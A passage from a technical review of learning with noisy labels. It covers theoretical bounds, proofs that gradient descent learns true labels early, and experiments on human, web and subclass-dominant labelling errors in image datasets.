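Now take all problems with $K$ classes in which at most a share $\lambda$ of inputs has a score of $\kappa$ or less. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues prove that, for any learning rule using $n$ noisy examples, the expected excess error on some of these problems is at least about

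$$\frac{K-1}{K}\,\lambda+\frac{c}{\kappa\sqrt n},$$

where $c$ is a constant. The right-hand term shrinks as data accumulate. The left-hand one never does, and the proof behind it is the argument about the two worlds with $K$ worlds in place of two. It puts a share $\lambda$ of the inputs at a single point where the noisy label is always class 1, and lets the true class be any of the $K$. Since the labels there carry no information about the truth, no learner can beat random guessing, which is wrong with probability $(K-1)/K$.

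The matching upper bound is for the simplest method available, which is to pretend that the labels are correct and choose the classifier that makes the fewest errors on them. This is Angluin and Laird's rule again, 36 years later. Its expected excess error is at most about

$$\lambda+\frac{C}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac Vn},$$

leaving out logarithmic factors. Here $C$ is another constant and $V$ measures the richness of the set of classifiers, which must include the best classifier for the noisy labels. Because the two bounds nearly agree, Zhu and colleagues call ignoring the noise nearly optimal.

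"Optimal" here refers to worst-case guarantees. With two classes, the permanent part of the lower bound is $\lambda/2$ and that of the upper bound is $\lambda$. The lower value corresponds to guessing on the Sphynx photographs, and the upper value to getting all of them wrong. Without outside information, no method can guarantee much better results than the simple method, even though the simple method classifies every Sphynx as a dog.

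If weak signals become rare quickly enough as the score approaches zero, the only error that remains with unlimited data comes from inputs whose score is exactly zero. Inputs where the correct label leads only slightly are slow to learn, but a learner eventually gets them right.

### When ignoring the noise costs nothing

There is no permanent loss if the best classifier for the noisy labels and the best classifier for the clean labels agree on every input, a condition Zhu and colleagues call *immunity*. If every input has an unambiguous true class, immunity holds exactly when that class is the single most common label for every kind of input. Subclass-dominant noise, such as labeling airplanes on the ground as automobiles, violates this condition.

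The condition can hold even when most labels are wrong, if the errors spread evenly over many wrong classes. Zhu and colleagues tested this by training a small convolutional network on MNIST with symmetric noise. Its accuracy stayed close to the best possible until about 90% of the labels were wrong, then fell sharply. With two classes, the drop came at 50%.

If some inputs are truly ambiguous, the requirement is much stricter. To guarantee immunity whatever the clean probabilities are, errors at each input must be spread equally over all the wrong classes, though the total error rate may vary between inputs. Human annotators favour particular wrong answers, so this guarantee is of limited use for their labels.

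In practice, a large network that treats noisy labels as correct also ends up memorizing them. Zhu and colleagues avoid this by taking image features from DINOv2, a model trained without labels, and fitting only a linear classifier to the noisy labels. They tested the method on versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 that contain real human errors. On CIFAR-100 it reached 83.17% accuracy, against 73.79% for the best of four competing methods. On the noisiest version of CIFAR-10, with 40.21% of labels wrong, it came second with 95.71%, behind 96.34%. Much of this accuracy is probably due to DINOv2, since Zhu and colleagues find that accuracy depends on the quality of the features. But the results suggest that even when people mislabel 40% of images, the correct label is usually still the most likely one for a given image.

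### Average noise and noise within a group

The favourable theorems need a condition to hold at every input, whereas published error rates are mostly averages. The rarity of error rates above one half in real datasets therefore doesn't rule out cases like the Sphynx or show that the theorems apply.

Suppose 10,000 photographs include 200 of Sphynxes. Annotators mislabel 180 of those and a random 5% (490) of the rest. The noise rate is 6.7% overall and 90% among the Sphynxes. With unlimited data from these annotators, the classifier that best predicts their labels would classify 98% of the photographs correctly and get every Sphynx wrong.

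The objection is partly right, because a low average noise rate limits the total damage. With two classes, an input is spoiled if its labels are wrong at least half the time. A 5% noise rate can spoil at most 10% of inputs, because mislabeling that many half the time already accounts for the full 5%. That is often acceptable when only overall accuracy matters, but not in a diagnostic tool, where the spoiled inputs might all be patients with one form of a disease.

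Within that limit, the average noise rate is a poor guide to how many images are beyond recovery. Zhu and colleagues estimated the relative signal strength on the noisiest version of CIFAR-10 by training one linear classifier on the clean labels and another on the noisy ones, then comparing their predicted probabilities. They conjecture that the signal strength is zero for at most 4% of images, even though 40% of the labels are wrong. Relabelling the airplanes made only 2.7% of labels wrong, but all of those errors fell on images where the signal strength is zero. The share of images beyond recovery may therefore be similar in the two datasets, although one has about fifteen times as many errors. The 4% is a rough figure, since a linear classifier could miss a small subclass whose labels are mostly wrong. To measure the noise within each group directly, researchers need correct labels for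 that group, and only some of the experiments on human errors have them.

Testing the classifier on held-out photographs will not reveal the problem if the same annotators labelled them. A model that classifies every Sphynx as a dog would agree with 90% of their Sphynx labels, while a model that correctly classifies every Sphynx as a cat would agree with 10%.

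## The proofs of early learning and where each uses its assumption about errors (2019 to 2025)

The limits in the previous section apply to every learning algorithm. The proofs of early learning cover only gradient descent and address a narrower question, which is whether a model passes through a stage where it predicts the true labels before it fits all the training labels. Because World A and World B produce the same training sets, a proof that it does must assume something about the errors that excludes World A.

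All four proofs below rely on the local majority of labels being correct. Random errors are one way to get such a majority, and three of the proofs assume them. The earliest lets an adversary choose the errors, so the usual summary that errors must be random is inaccurate.

### Tight clusters with a few errors in each

Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019), in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, assume that the inputs form $K$ tight clusters of roughly equal size. Each input is a vector of length 1 within a small distance $\varepsilon_0$ of its cluster's centre. All inputs in a cluster belong to the same class, but a class may have several clusters. Cats, for example, might have one for tabbies and another for Siamese. Each class has a label between −1 and 1, and any two labels differ by at least $\delta$. If dogs are −1 and cats are +1, then $\delta=2$.

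The noise model requires only that at most a fraction $\rho$ of the labels in each cluster be wrong. It doesn't restrict how the errors arise, so an adversary could inspect the whole dataset and choose which labels to change, and what to change them to, within that limit. The only randomness in the theorem is in the network's starting weights.

The network has one hidden layer and is trained by gradient descent with a squared loss. Its predicted class is the one whose number is nearest to its output. If $\rho\le\delta/8$, the clusters are tight enough and the hidden layer is wide enough, then with high probability a network stopped after a certain number of steps correctly classifies every input within $\varepsilon_0$ of a centre, including the mislabelled training examples. With labels −1 and +1, this allows up to 25% of each cluster to be mislabelled. Apart from logarithmic terms, the required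 width and number of steps depend on the clusters, not on the number of examples.

The proof is easiest to follow when $\varepsilon_0=0$, so that all the inputs in a cluster are identical. The network then has to give them all the same output, and each gradient step moves those outputs together. Training can therefore respond only to the average label of the cluster. Let $e_i$ be the noisy label of example $i$ minus its true label. A wrong label is off by at most 2, and at most a fraction $\rho$ of the $n_\ell$ labels in cluster $\ell$ are wrong, so

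$$\Big|\frac{1}{n_\ell}\sum_{i\in\ell}e_i\Big|\le 2\rho.$$

The proof uses its noise assumption in the following step, which needs only the cap $\rho$ on label errors. After enough steps of training, the output is within $2\rho$ of the cluster's average noisy label, and so within $4\rho$ of the true label. The nearest class is the correct one if that error is at most $\delta/2$, which is guaranteed when $\rho\le\delta/8$.

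Half of the $4\rho$ allows for unfinished training. With identical inputs, further training shrinks that half to zero and the output converges to the average label. For two classes, this average has the right sign whenever fewer than half the labels are wrong. The proof's 25% limit therefore comes from its allowance for unfinished training, and the true limit in this idealised case is 50%.

With more than two classes, putting the labels on a number line can place a cluster's average label nearest to the wrong class even when most of its labels are correct. Take three classes at −1, 0 and 1, and a cluster whose true label is −1. If 30% of its labels are wrong and all of those are +1, the average is −0.4, and the nearest class is 0, even though none of the labels is 0. With ten evenly spaced classes, $\delta$ is 2/9 and the cap falls to 2.8%. In experiments, early stopping worked with far more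 errors. Li and colleagues trained a four-layer network on MNIST with a separate output for each digit. When they stopped it early, it predicted nearly all the true training labels even with half the labels corrupted at random.

If the inputs in a cluster are identical, the network can never memorize the errors, so there is no need to stop early. When $\varepsilon_0$ is above zero, the network can memorize them, but only by magnifying a small difference between neighbouring inputs into a large difference in output. Li and colleagues show that for two inputs $\varepsilon_0$ apart with labels $\delta$ apart, the weights must move a distance of order $\delta/\varepsilon_0$ from initialization. Fitting the true labels requires much less movement, so the network fits them first.

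It is less clear how tight the clusters must be in practice. In one simulation, Li and colleagues scattered 400 points loosely around two centres, at a distance of 0.5, and flipped about 15% of the labels. The network still learned to classify the points well in a few iterations and fitted the errors much later. They also used 10,000 images of airplanes and automobiles to measure how a network trained on CIFAR-10 responds to changes in its roughly 270,000 parameters. Only 10 to 20 independent patterns of response were more than a tenth as strong as the strongest. A step of gradient descent therefore changes the outputs mostly in a few coordinated ways, as the proof assumes. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but it does not show whether examples whose outputs change together have mostly correct labels.

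### Broad clouds and a linear classifier

Liu and colleagues found that early learning can happen without tight clusters or a neural network. Their model has two classes, centred at $v$ and $-v$, where $v$ is a vector of length 1. Each input is its class centre plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $p$ coordinates. The noise vector has a length of about $\sigma\sqrt p$, much larger than the distance of 2 between the centres. If the class centred at $v$ is cats and the other is dogs, a typical cat is almost as far from another cat as from a dog, and the cats share only a small shift towards $v$.

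With probability $\Delta$, the result of a fair coin toss replaces the label, so the flip rate is $\Delta/2$ and stays below one half. The linear classifier computes $\theta\cdot x$ for a weight vector $\theta$ and predicts + if the result is positive. The ideal $\theta$ points along $v$. Gradient descent starts from a random $\theta$ and minimises the cross-entropy loss.

In the theorem, the number of examples $n$ and the dimension $p$ grow together, with $p/n$ between $1-\Delta/2$ and 1. With 1,000 examples and $\Delta=0.4$, that means between 800 and 1,000 dimensions. If $\sigma$ is small enough for the given $\Delta$, training goes through two phases with high probability. In the first, each step is well correlated with $v$, and accuracy on the mislabelled examples rises from about 50% to over 99.99%, while the residuals of the correctly labelled examples shrink and those of the mislabelled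 ones grow. In the second, the classifier ends up fitting every noisy label.

The key step is to find where the first gradient points. Write the true and noisy labels as $s_i$ and $\tilde s_i$, each +1 or −1. At the start the residuals all have about the same size, so gradient descent moves $\theta$ roughly along the average of $\tilde s_i x_i$. An input from class $s_i$ has an average component of $s_i$ along $v$. The product $\tilde s_i s_i$ is +1 for a correct label and −1 for a wrong one, so with many examples

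$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \tilde s_i\,x_i\cdot v\;\to\;\Big(1-\frac\Delta2\Big)-\frac\Delta2=1-\Delta.$$

The noise assumption enters here, as the share of correct labels minus the share of wrong ones. The proof then shows that the cosine of the angle between each step and $v$ is at least 1/6 throughout the first phase, so the angle is at most about 80 degrees. This is a strong signal in 1,000 dimensions, where a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.03 with $v$.

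The first phase would probably still occur if the errors weren't random, although Liu and colleagues prove it only for random labels. If somebody picked 20% of the examples by hand and flipped their labels, the surplus along $v$ would still be close to 0.6, because with a small $\sigma$ the inputs differ little in that direction. Errors concentrated on particular inputs would also tilt the gradient towards whatever those inputs share, though a small $\sigma$ limits the tilt too. Liu and colleagues use randomness again in the proof of the final phase, memorization, where they count how many ways of labelling the inputs a linear classifier can fit and show that the noisy labelling is almost certainly one of them.

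### Wrong gradients that cancel

Liu, Abedsoltan and Belkin (2023), in *On Emergence of Clean-Priority Learning in Early Stopped Neural Networks*, point out that the tight-cluster assumption requires several correctly labelled examples at practically the same location as each mislabelled one. They say there must be at least one divided by the noise rate, so at least five when 20% of labels are wrong. Real datasets often have no such near-duplicates; a photograph of a cat on a sofa, for example, may be the only one of its kind.

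In their own argument, Liu, Abedsoltan and Belkin compare the gradient directions $\nabla_\theta z(x)$ of different inputs. For infinitely wide two-layer networks at random initialization, they calculate the angle between these directions from the angle between the inputs. In a linear network the two angles are equal. With ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, their formula gives an angle of about 37 degrees for inputs 30 degrees apart and about 81 degrees for inputs at right angles. Similar inputs therefore change the parameters in similar directions, even if they are not near-duplicates.

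Now take all the training examples whose true class is "cat", and suppose that a random fraction $r<\tfrac12$ of them have the label "dog". Because the errors are random, the mislabelled cats look like the other cats on average. Both groups have the same average direction $\nabla_\theta z$. At the start their residuals are equal in size and opposite in sign. The summed gradients of the two groups then differ only in sign and in the number of examples:

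$$g_{\text{wrong}}=-\frac{r}{1-r}\,g_{\text{correct}},\qquad g_{\text{correct}}+g_{\text{wrong}}=(1-2r)\,g_{\text{true}},$$

where $g_{\text{true}}$ is what the gradient would be if every label were correct. The wrong examples cancel part of the push from the correct ones and leave its direction alone. With 40% of labels wrong, the network takes steps in the right direction at one fifth of the normal length. The factor $1-2r$ is the same one by which random flips narrow the gaps between rules in Angluin and Laird's customs office.

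The proof relies on the errors being random at the step where the two groups get the same average direction. If annotators mislabelled mainly hairless cats, the average gradient from the wrong labels would point along features of hairless cats, and the gradients from ordinary cats would not cancel it exactly. A majority of correct labels could still keep the network moving the right way for most cats, but the equation above would no longer hold.

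Even for random errors, the equation covers only the start of training. For later steps, Liu, Abedsoltan and Belkin assume that the wrong gradient in each class remains exactly opposite to the correct one and shorter. They justify this by noting that the directions $\nabla_\theta z(x)$ barely change in very wide networks. This is reasonable support but not proof, because how much each direction counts also depends on the residuals. A correctly labelled cat has a residual of size $1-f(x)$, which is large if the photograph is hard for the network, while a mislabelled one has a residual of size $f(x)$, which is large if the photograph is easy. If some cats are easier than others, the two sums weight the cats differently and can stop being exact opposites.

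Under this assumption, every step equals a shorter step on the true labels, so the loss on correctly labeled examples falls and the loss on mislabeled ones rises. The combined gradient of the mislabeled examples then becomes as large as that of the correct ones, as it did with the ten tabbies. Liu, Abedsoltan and Belkin measured this on handwritten 7s and 9s with 40% of labels flipped. The gradient from the correct examples began about 1.5 times as long as the gradient from the mislabeled ones, matching their 60 to 40 ratio. The two were about the same length by the time the test error reached its lowest point. Until then, the network's disagreement with the wrong labels rose from 50% towards 100%.

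With $C$ classes, they analyse each output of the network as a separate yes-or-no classifier. In the output for the true class, the correct gradient is initially longer by a factor of $(C-1)(1-r)/r$, or 13.5 for ten classes with 40% of labels wrong. With ten classes the factor stays above 1 until 90% of the labels are wrong, but it decides the prediction only if the errors are spread evenly over the wrong classes. Suppose that 60% of the images of one digit have the same wrong label. The factor for the true class is still 6, yet the early updates raise the score of the wrong class faster, because 60% of the images carry its label and only 40% carry the true one. The result therefore requires the correct label to be the most common one, as immunity does.

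### A network whose features change

Han, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* that both of the neural-network proofs above apply only to networks whose weights stay close to their starting values or whose hidden layers are infinitely wide. In this regime, known as lazy training, the gradient direction for each input hardly changes, so the network treats the same inputs as similar throughout training. Networks in practice are useful largely because they learn new features, and this changes which inputs they treat as similar.

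Han and colleagues therefore analyse a small convolutional network that does learn features. Every input consists of two patches in random order. One holds the signal, which is a fixed vector $\mu$ for class +1 and $-\mu$ for class −1. The other holds a random background unrelated to the class. In a photo of a cat on a sofa, the cat would be the signal and the sofa the background. The network has two layers and uses ReLU units, and gradient descent trains only the first layer.

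The theorem assumes that label errors are class-conditional, with fixed flip rates of $\tau_+$ for true positives and $\tau_-$ for true negatives, both below one half. It also needs backgrounds of very high dimension, so that no two are alike, and a signal of a particular strength. If the signal is too weak, the network memorizes backgrounds from the beginning.

The proof splits each unit's weights into its starting value, a multiple $\gamma$ of the signal and a multiple $\rho_i$ of each training background. (This $\rho_i$ has nothing to do with the cap $\rho$ in the cluster proof.) A large $\gamma$ means that the network has learned what a cat looks like. A large $\rho_i$ means that it has memorized the background of example $i$. Averaged over units, the score in favour of the label in the training set is approximately

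$$\gamma+\rho_i\ \text{ for a correct label,}\qquad \rho_i-\gamma\ \text{ for a wrong one.}$$

For a mislabelled example, the signal ($\gamma$) and the memorized background ($\rho_i$) have opposing effects on the prediction. The network predicts the true class as long as $\gamma$ is larger. Once $\rho_i$ exceeds $\gamma$, the network has memorized the error.

So which grows faster? Each background appears in one training example, so only that example raises $\rho_i$. The signal is common to a whole class, and one step changes its coefficient by

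$$\frac{\eta\,\|\mu\|^2}{nm}\Big(\sum_{\text{correct}}|\ell'_i|-\sum_{\text{wrong}}|\ell'_i|\Big),$$

where $|\ell'_i|$ is the size of the residual, $m$ is the number of units for each class, and the sums run over the examples whose signal activates the unit. This difference is where the noise assumption enters. Early in training the residuals are all close to one half, so the bracket is positive if correct labels outnumber wrong ones. A unit responds to the signal of only one true class at a time, which is why both flip rates have to be below one half and a low average would not do.

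A bare majority of correct labels is not quite enough here, because $\gamma$ also has to outpace the memorization of backgrounds. Han and colleagues simulated 100 training examples with 10% of labels flipped, a signal of length 20, and a background of 2,000 coordinates with a standard deviation of 1. Under the update rule, $\gamma$ initially grows about eight times as fast as a typical $\rho_i$. With 45% of labels flipped, the two would grow at about the same speed and the early phase would be in doubt, even though most labels would still be correct.

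The theorem describes two stages. At the end of the first, the network classifies every training example according to its true label, including the mislabelled ones. Stopping there gives a very low test error and makes sample selection work perfectly, since every correctly labelled example has a loss of at most $\log 2$ and every mislabelled one a loss of at least $\log 2$. By the end of the second stage, the training loss is close to zero and the network has memorized a substantial share of the wrong labels.

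The theorem also shows that the final test error is at least half the smaller flip rate, which is 10% if both rates are 20%. This bound depends on an unusual test set in which each input reuses the background of a training example, with some fresh noise added, so a memorized sofa can reappear behind a different animal. Han and colleagues intend this to represent misleading features that recur in real data. The bound does not show that memorization does the same harm when the backgrounds are new, and Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's results with larger networks suggest that it sometimes does very little.

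In a more realistic test, Han and colleagues trained a standard image network on CIFAR-10 airplanes and automobiles with 20% of labels flipped at random. The network's agreement with the wrong labels first dropped, then rose to 100%. Its predictions relied on wings and car outlines in the early epochs, but on scattered bits of background in the late ones. Han and colleagues state that their analysis does not cover label errors that depend on the input.

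### Correct local majorities

The four proofs use different models, but label errors enter each one through a sum in which wrong labels offset correct ones.

| Proof | Inputs and model | Errors the theorem allows | Where the errors enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Tight clusters, one hidden layer | Any choice of errors, up to $\delta/8$ of each cluster | Average label of each cluster |
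| Liu and colleagues | Two broad Gaussian clouds, linear classifier | Random, flip rate $\Delta/2$ below one half | Component of the average gradient along $v$ |
| Liu, Abedsoltan and Belkin | Classes of similar inputs, very wide network | Random, fewer than half the labels | Wrong gradients cancel part of the correct ones |
| Han and colleagues | Signal and background patches, two-layer convolutional network | Random, $\tau_+$ and $\tau_-$ both below one half | Growth of the signal coefficient $\gamma$ |

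For two classes, the update rule gives the general form of this sum. At the start all predictions are near one half, so one step on the whole training set changes the score of an input $x$ by approximately

$$\frac{\eta}{2}\sum_{i=1}^n \tilde s_i\;\nabla_\theta z(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta z(x_i).$$

This is a weighted vote on the class of $x$. Each training example counts towards its noisy label, in proportion to how closely its gradient direction matches that of $x$. The network's first step is towards the true class of $x$ if the correct votes outweigh the wrong ones. This is the exact form of the correct local majority, where "local" is defined by the network's gradients rather than by what people find similar. The proofs add conditions on the inputs and the model so that the early advantage lasts for more than one step.

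Random errors usually leave the correct labels in the majority. If 20% of all labels are wrong at random, about 20% are wrong in any large group of similar inputs, however the groups are drawn. Among ten similar photographs, there is about a 3% chance that five or more labels are wrong, in which case the correct labels have no majority. Among a hundred, that chance is negligible. Randomness therefore doesn't guarantee a correct majority for rare kinds of input. The cluster theorem shows that it isn't necessary either, because an annotator whose errors follow a pattern does no harm to early learning in that theorem if the errors stay under the cap in every cluster.

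Whether Li and colleagues' theorem applies depends on where the clusters are. Suppose a dataset includes 2,000 photographs of cats, 200 of them Sphynxes, and annotators have labelled 180 of the Sphynxes "dog" and everything else correctly. If all the cats form one tight cluster, only 9% of its labels are wrong, so the theorem applies and a network stopped early classifies every Sphynx as a cat.

But a hairless cat looks quite unlike a tabby, and the Sphynxes may well form their own cluster, in which 90% of the labels are wrong. The theorem then guarantees the wrong answer. The proof uses a cluster's true class only as the label that most of its members have, so it works just as well with "dog" as the true class. The 20 correct "cat" labels then count as the errors. They make up 10% of the cluster, well under the cap of 25%, so early stopping provably yields a network that classifies every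 Sphynx as a dog, including the 20 that annotators labelled correctly. The same is true of any subclass-dominant noise where the mislabelled subclass forms its own cluster and the wrong labels make up at least 75% of it. The theorem takes the clusters as given, and only experiments can show which real inputs a network groups together.

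## Experiments with realistic and input-dependent errors (2017 to 2026)

Researchers need a dataset with both realistic errors and correct labels to find out which inputs a network groups together, but few such datasets exist. Most experiments therefore use synthetic errors, which a researcher, a formula or another network adds to a clean dataset. A few use errors from people or from the text of web pages. The synthetic experiments give the clearest evidence that a network can learn consistent errors straight away, but they can't show how common such errors are.

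### Errors skewed towards particular classes

Symmetric noise spreads errors evenly over the wrong classes, but people favour some wrong answers over others. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017) tested whether that difference matters. The experiments kept every correctly labelled example and added others with unreliable labels. Evenly spread errors did little harm. With 100 randomly labelled digits added for each correctly labelled one, only 11 in every 101 labels were correct, barely more than chance, yet a convolutional network classified 91% of MNIST test digits correctly.

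For the skewed errors, Rolnick and colleagues used 20 unreliable labels for each reliable one. If the unreliable labels are spread evenly, the true class gets about 14% of all labels and each wrong class about 9.5%. They then shifted the errors towards one wrong class until it was as common as the true one. In different runs, they favoured the class that networks most often confuse with the true one, the class that networks least often confuse with it, or a random class. In every case, accuracy stayed close to its level under even errors until the favoured wrong class was nearly as common as the true one.

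The immunity condition predicts this result. The errors depended on the class but not on the image, so the correct label was the most common one among both neat and scrawled 3s. Unlike the Sphynx photographs, no group of digits had a wrong label as its most common one.

The design also made memorization harder than usual. Rolnick and colleagues reused the same images, so each image appeared once with its correct label and about 20 times with labels drawn from the error distribution. A network cannot memorize one wrong label for such an image. This difficulty probably doesn't explain the result, because a check with evenly spread errors on fresh digits gave almost identical accuracy.

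### Errors from image search

In *Beyond Synthetic Noise*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2020) replaced synthetic errors with mistakes found on the web. They searched Google Images for the class names in two datasets, Mini-ImageNet (100 everyday classes) and Stanford Cars (196 models of car). Three to five people checked whether each image matched its label, making about 800,000 judgements on 212,588 images. Jiang and colleagues used these checks to replace correctly labelled training images with wrongly labelled web images at ten controlled levels, from 0% to 80%. They compared the results with those from symmetric noise at the same levels.

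Like Arpit et al., "Beyond Synthetic Noise" (Jiang et al., 2020) looked for early learning as a peak in validation accuracy followed by a fall. With symmetric noise, the fall grew steeply as the noise rate rose. With web errors, it was much smaller, and on Stanford Cars it was close to zero. The paper concluded that networks "may not learn patterns first" when the errors come from the web, and that early stopping may not help much for such errors.

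But the same experiments found that web errors do less harm than symmetric ones. Networks trained from scratch on Stanford Cars reached a peak accuracy of 77.7% with web errors and 53.8% with symmetric errors, averaged over the ten levels. On Mini-ImageNet the figures were 64.9% and 58.3%. Web errors also reduced accuracy much less than symmetric errors at the end of training.

The missing fall in validation accuracy could have either of two explanations. The networks may have learned the web errors as early as the correct labels, so that there was never a phase when they had learned mainly the correct ones. Or they may have learned the correct labels first and then memorized the web errors without losing much accuracy, as Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's larger networks did with random labels. Validation accuracy can't distinguish these explanations. Doing so would require a record of what the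 networks predicted for the mislabelled images, which is how Liu and colleagues measured early learning.

Even that record would not be enough for many of the web images, because they belong to none of the listed classes. For example, a search for one car model can return a picture of another model that is not in the dataset. The network therefore cannot predict the true class of these images, either early or late in training.

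Images that belong to none of the listed classes may also be less harmful. When Rolnick and colleagues diluted CIFAR-10 with randomly labelled images from CIFAR-100, a related dataset with different classes, accuracy fell only about half as much as it did with mislabelled CIFAR-10 images. Under symmetric noise, every mislabelled image belongs to one of the listed classes. The comparison by Jiang and colleagues therefore changes both the pattern of the errors and the kind of image mislabelled, and it is hard to say how much each contributes.

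A training method that works well on symmetric noise may help much less with realistic errors. On Mini-ImageNet with half the labels wrong, a method that favours low-loss examples and blends pairs of images improved peak accuracy by 16.3% for symmetric noise but by only 2.4% for web errors.

### The Clothing1M test

Chen and colleagues showed that label errors in Clothing1M depend on the input, without knowing the true label of each image. Clothing1M contains a million photographs from shopping websites in 14 classes. The labels come from the text around each photograph, and roughly two in five are wrong.

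Suppose the errors were class-conditional. Then the photograph would be no help in predicting the label beyond revealing the true class. The best possible strategy would be to identify the true class and answer with that class's most common label. If $w_p$ is the share of photographs in class $p$ and $M_{p,q}$ is the probability that class $p$ gets label $q$, then any classifier would disagree with the labels of new photographs at a rate of at least

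$$1-\sum_p w_p\max_q M_{p,q}.$$

Based on 14,000 photographs with corrected labels and a published estimate of the matrix $M$, this minimum is 38.2%. Chen and colleagues trained a standard 50-layer network on half of the million photographs and tested it on the other half, using the noisy labels as the answer key. The network disagreed with 16.05% of those labels, 22 percentage points below the estimated minimum. If the errors were class-conditional, a result like this would have a probability of less than $10^{-21250}$. This probability accounts only for chance in which photographs were held out and treats the estimated matrix as exact. But for the class-conditional model to hold, the estimated minimum would have to be 22 points too high, which seems very unlikely.

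The network had learned to predict labelling errors on photographs it had never seen. Early learning can still work with input-dependent errors if the correct label is the most common one for every kind of photograph, but the same figures suggest that on Clothing1M it often isn't. If it always were, no predictor could match more of the labels than the true class does, which is at most 61.8%. The network matched 84%. The difference must come from photographs whose most common label is wrong. Each of these can add at most one match, so they must make up at least 22% of the dataset.

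That figure is rough because it assumes that each photograph has one true class and inherits any error in the estimated matrix. Shops may also use near-identical photographs with the same text. If some of these fell on both sides of the split, the network could have recalled their labels instead of predicting them. Still, the conclusion fits another result from Chen and colleagues, who found that a network with ordinary training reached only 69.07% accuracy on correctly labelled test photographs. The network appears to match the websites' labels more often than the true classes.

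### Errors copied from a network's own confusions

Clothing1M has a fixed and fairly high noise rate. To vary the rate, Chen and colleagues made synthetic errors from a network's mistakes. They trained the network on clean labels and averaged its predictions for each image over all of training. An 8 that the network repeatedly classified as a 6, for example, got a high mislabelling score. To reach a chosen noise rate, they relabelled the highest-scoring images, giving each the wrong label with the highest average prediction. They then trained new networks on the altered labels and compared them with networks trained on symmetric noise.

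Early learning was weaker with the input-dependent errors. Test accuracy still peaked before the network had fitted all the labels, but the peak was much lower than under symmetric noise, and accuracy fell less afterwards. On MNIST the decline began very early in training. The networks also fitted the input-dependent errors more easily. For individual mislabelled images, the predicted probability of the true class often rose and fell several times before the network settled on the wrong label. Chen and colleagues based a correction method, SEAL, on these fluctuations.

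By the last epoch, a network trained on MNIST with 40% of labels wrong classified 65.83% of the clean test digits correctly, and one trained with 20% wrong classified 85.62% correctly. In both cases, the test error was just under six percentage points below the noise rate. The networks had learned the errors as rules that carried over to new digits, such as "8s with a small upper loop are 6s".

This test is severe, perhaps more so than human errors would be. The procedure mislabels every image above a cut-off, so the most confusing digits have no equally confusing neighbours with correct labels. The errors also come from a network, so they follow the features that are easiest for networks to use, and different things may confuse people.

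### Human labels for the CIFAR images

CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N come closer to ordinary annotation. Wei and colleagues made them by having people relabel the CIFAR images, whose true classes were already known. Zhu and colleagues tested their linear classifier on these human errors.

Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Sample Selection Against Label Noise by Cutting Mislabeled Easy Examples*, trained networks on the human labels in the noisiest version of CIFAR-10N, about 40% of which are wrong, and on synthetic errors at a rate of 40%. Ordinary training gave a test accuracy of 80.00% with the human labels, 82.64% with symmetric noise and 82.82% with synthetic input-dependent noise. They also tested five methods designed for noisy labels. All five did worse with the human labels than with symmetric noise, by between 2 and 5 percentage points, and four did worse with the human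 labels than with synthetic input-dependent noise.

Human errors are therefore only moderately harder than the usual synthetic ones. Final accuracy doesn't show when the networks learned the errors, but there is indirect evidence that early learning still works for most of these images. The best of the five methods, Early Cutting, starts by keeping the examples whose labels the network learns early. It raised accuracy from 80.00% to 87.43%, and from 54.53% to 66.52% on CIFAR-100N. If the network had learned most of the human errors as early as the correct labels, the examples it kept would have been full of errors and these gains would be hard to explain. The result also agrees with Zhu and colleagues' estimate that the signal is entirely lost for at most 4% of the images in CIFAR-10N.

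### A subclass with the wrong label

These averages could obscure a small group of images with mostly wrong labels, such as the grounded airplanes that Bai and colleagues labelled as automobiles. They changed 1,350 labels, which is 2.7% of all labels and 27% of those for the 5,000 airplanes. The other 73% of the airplanes were in flight and kept their correct labels.

Correct labels outnumber wrong ones by almost three to one among all airplanes, but every grounded airplane is mislabeled. The label the network first learns for grounded airplanes shows whether it groups them with the other airplanes.

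Bai and colleagues trained an 18-layer network for 100 epochs. After each epoch, they counted the mislabelled images for which the network's prediction matched the wrong label. Under symmetric noise, the network learned the correct labels well before the wrong ones, so early stopping could separate them. When grounded airplanes were mislabelled as automobiles, the network learned the wrong label at the start of training, so early stopping could not prevent this error and still let the network learn the rest of the data. The network may have distinguished grounded airplanes from flying ones so quickly because grounded airplanes share roads and runways with cars, while most flying ones have the sky behind them.

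Bai and colleagues repeated the test on more classes using CIFAR-100, which divides 20 broad classes into five subclasses each. The aquatic mammals class, for example, contains beavers, dolphins, otters, seals and whales. The researchers relabelled whales as "fish" and similarly gave one subclass in each of the other 19 classes the label of a different broad class. Relabelling every image in these subclasses makes 20% of all labels wrong. At an overall error rate of 12%, 60% of the images in each affected subclass are mislabelled.

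They compared this with three other kinds of synthetic error at the same 20% rate. For each kind, they recorded the highest test accuracy the network reached during training. They then replaced the last layer with a new one and trained it on clean labels, keeping all the other layers frozen. This tests whether the earlier layers still represent the differences between the true classes.

| Synthetic errors, 20% of labels | Highest accuracy during training | Accuracy after retraining the final layer on clean labels |
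|---|---|---|
| None | 85.17% | 85.28% |
| Symmetric | 72.25% | 73.43% |
| Input-dependent | 72.41% | 76.51% |
| Random fifth of each class relabelled as the next class | 73.39% | 78.77% |
| One subclass of each class relabelled as the next class | 68.50% | 81.67% |

The 68.50% accuracy is very close to 68.1%, which is four fifths of the accuracy with clean labels. A network would score about this much if it classified the four correctly labelled subclasses as well as usual and got nearly every whale wrong. Because 68.50% is the highest accuracy from the entire run, even a perfect rule for early stopping could not have done better.

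Yet this kind of error damaged the earlier layers less than any other. Training a new final layer on clean labels raised accuracy to 81.67%, even though the network had trained for 300 epochs on the wrong labels. Because this required clean labels, it doesn't show that a network can correct the error unaided. The network evidently still distinguished whales from fish internally but had attached the label "fish" to both. Random errors do more damage to these layers, perhaps because the network has to memorize images one at a time to fit them, whereas it can fit this error by learning the single rule that whales are fish. Bai and colleagues use the earlier layers in their method, NoiseCluster.

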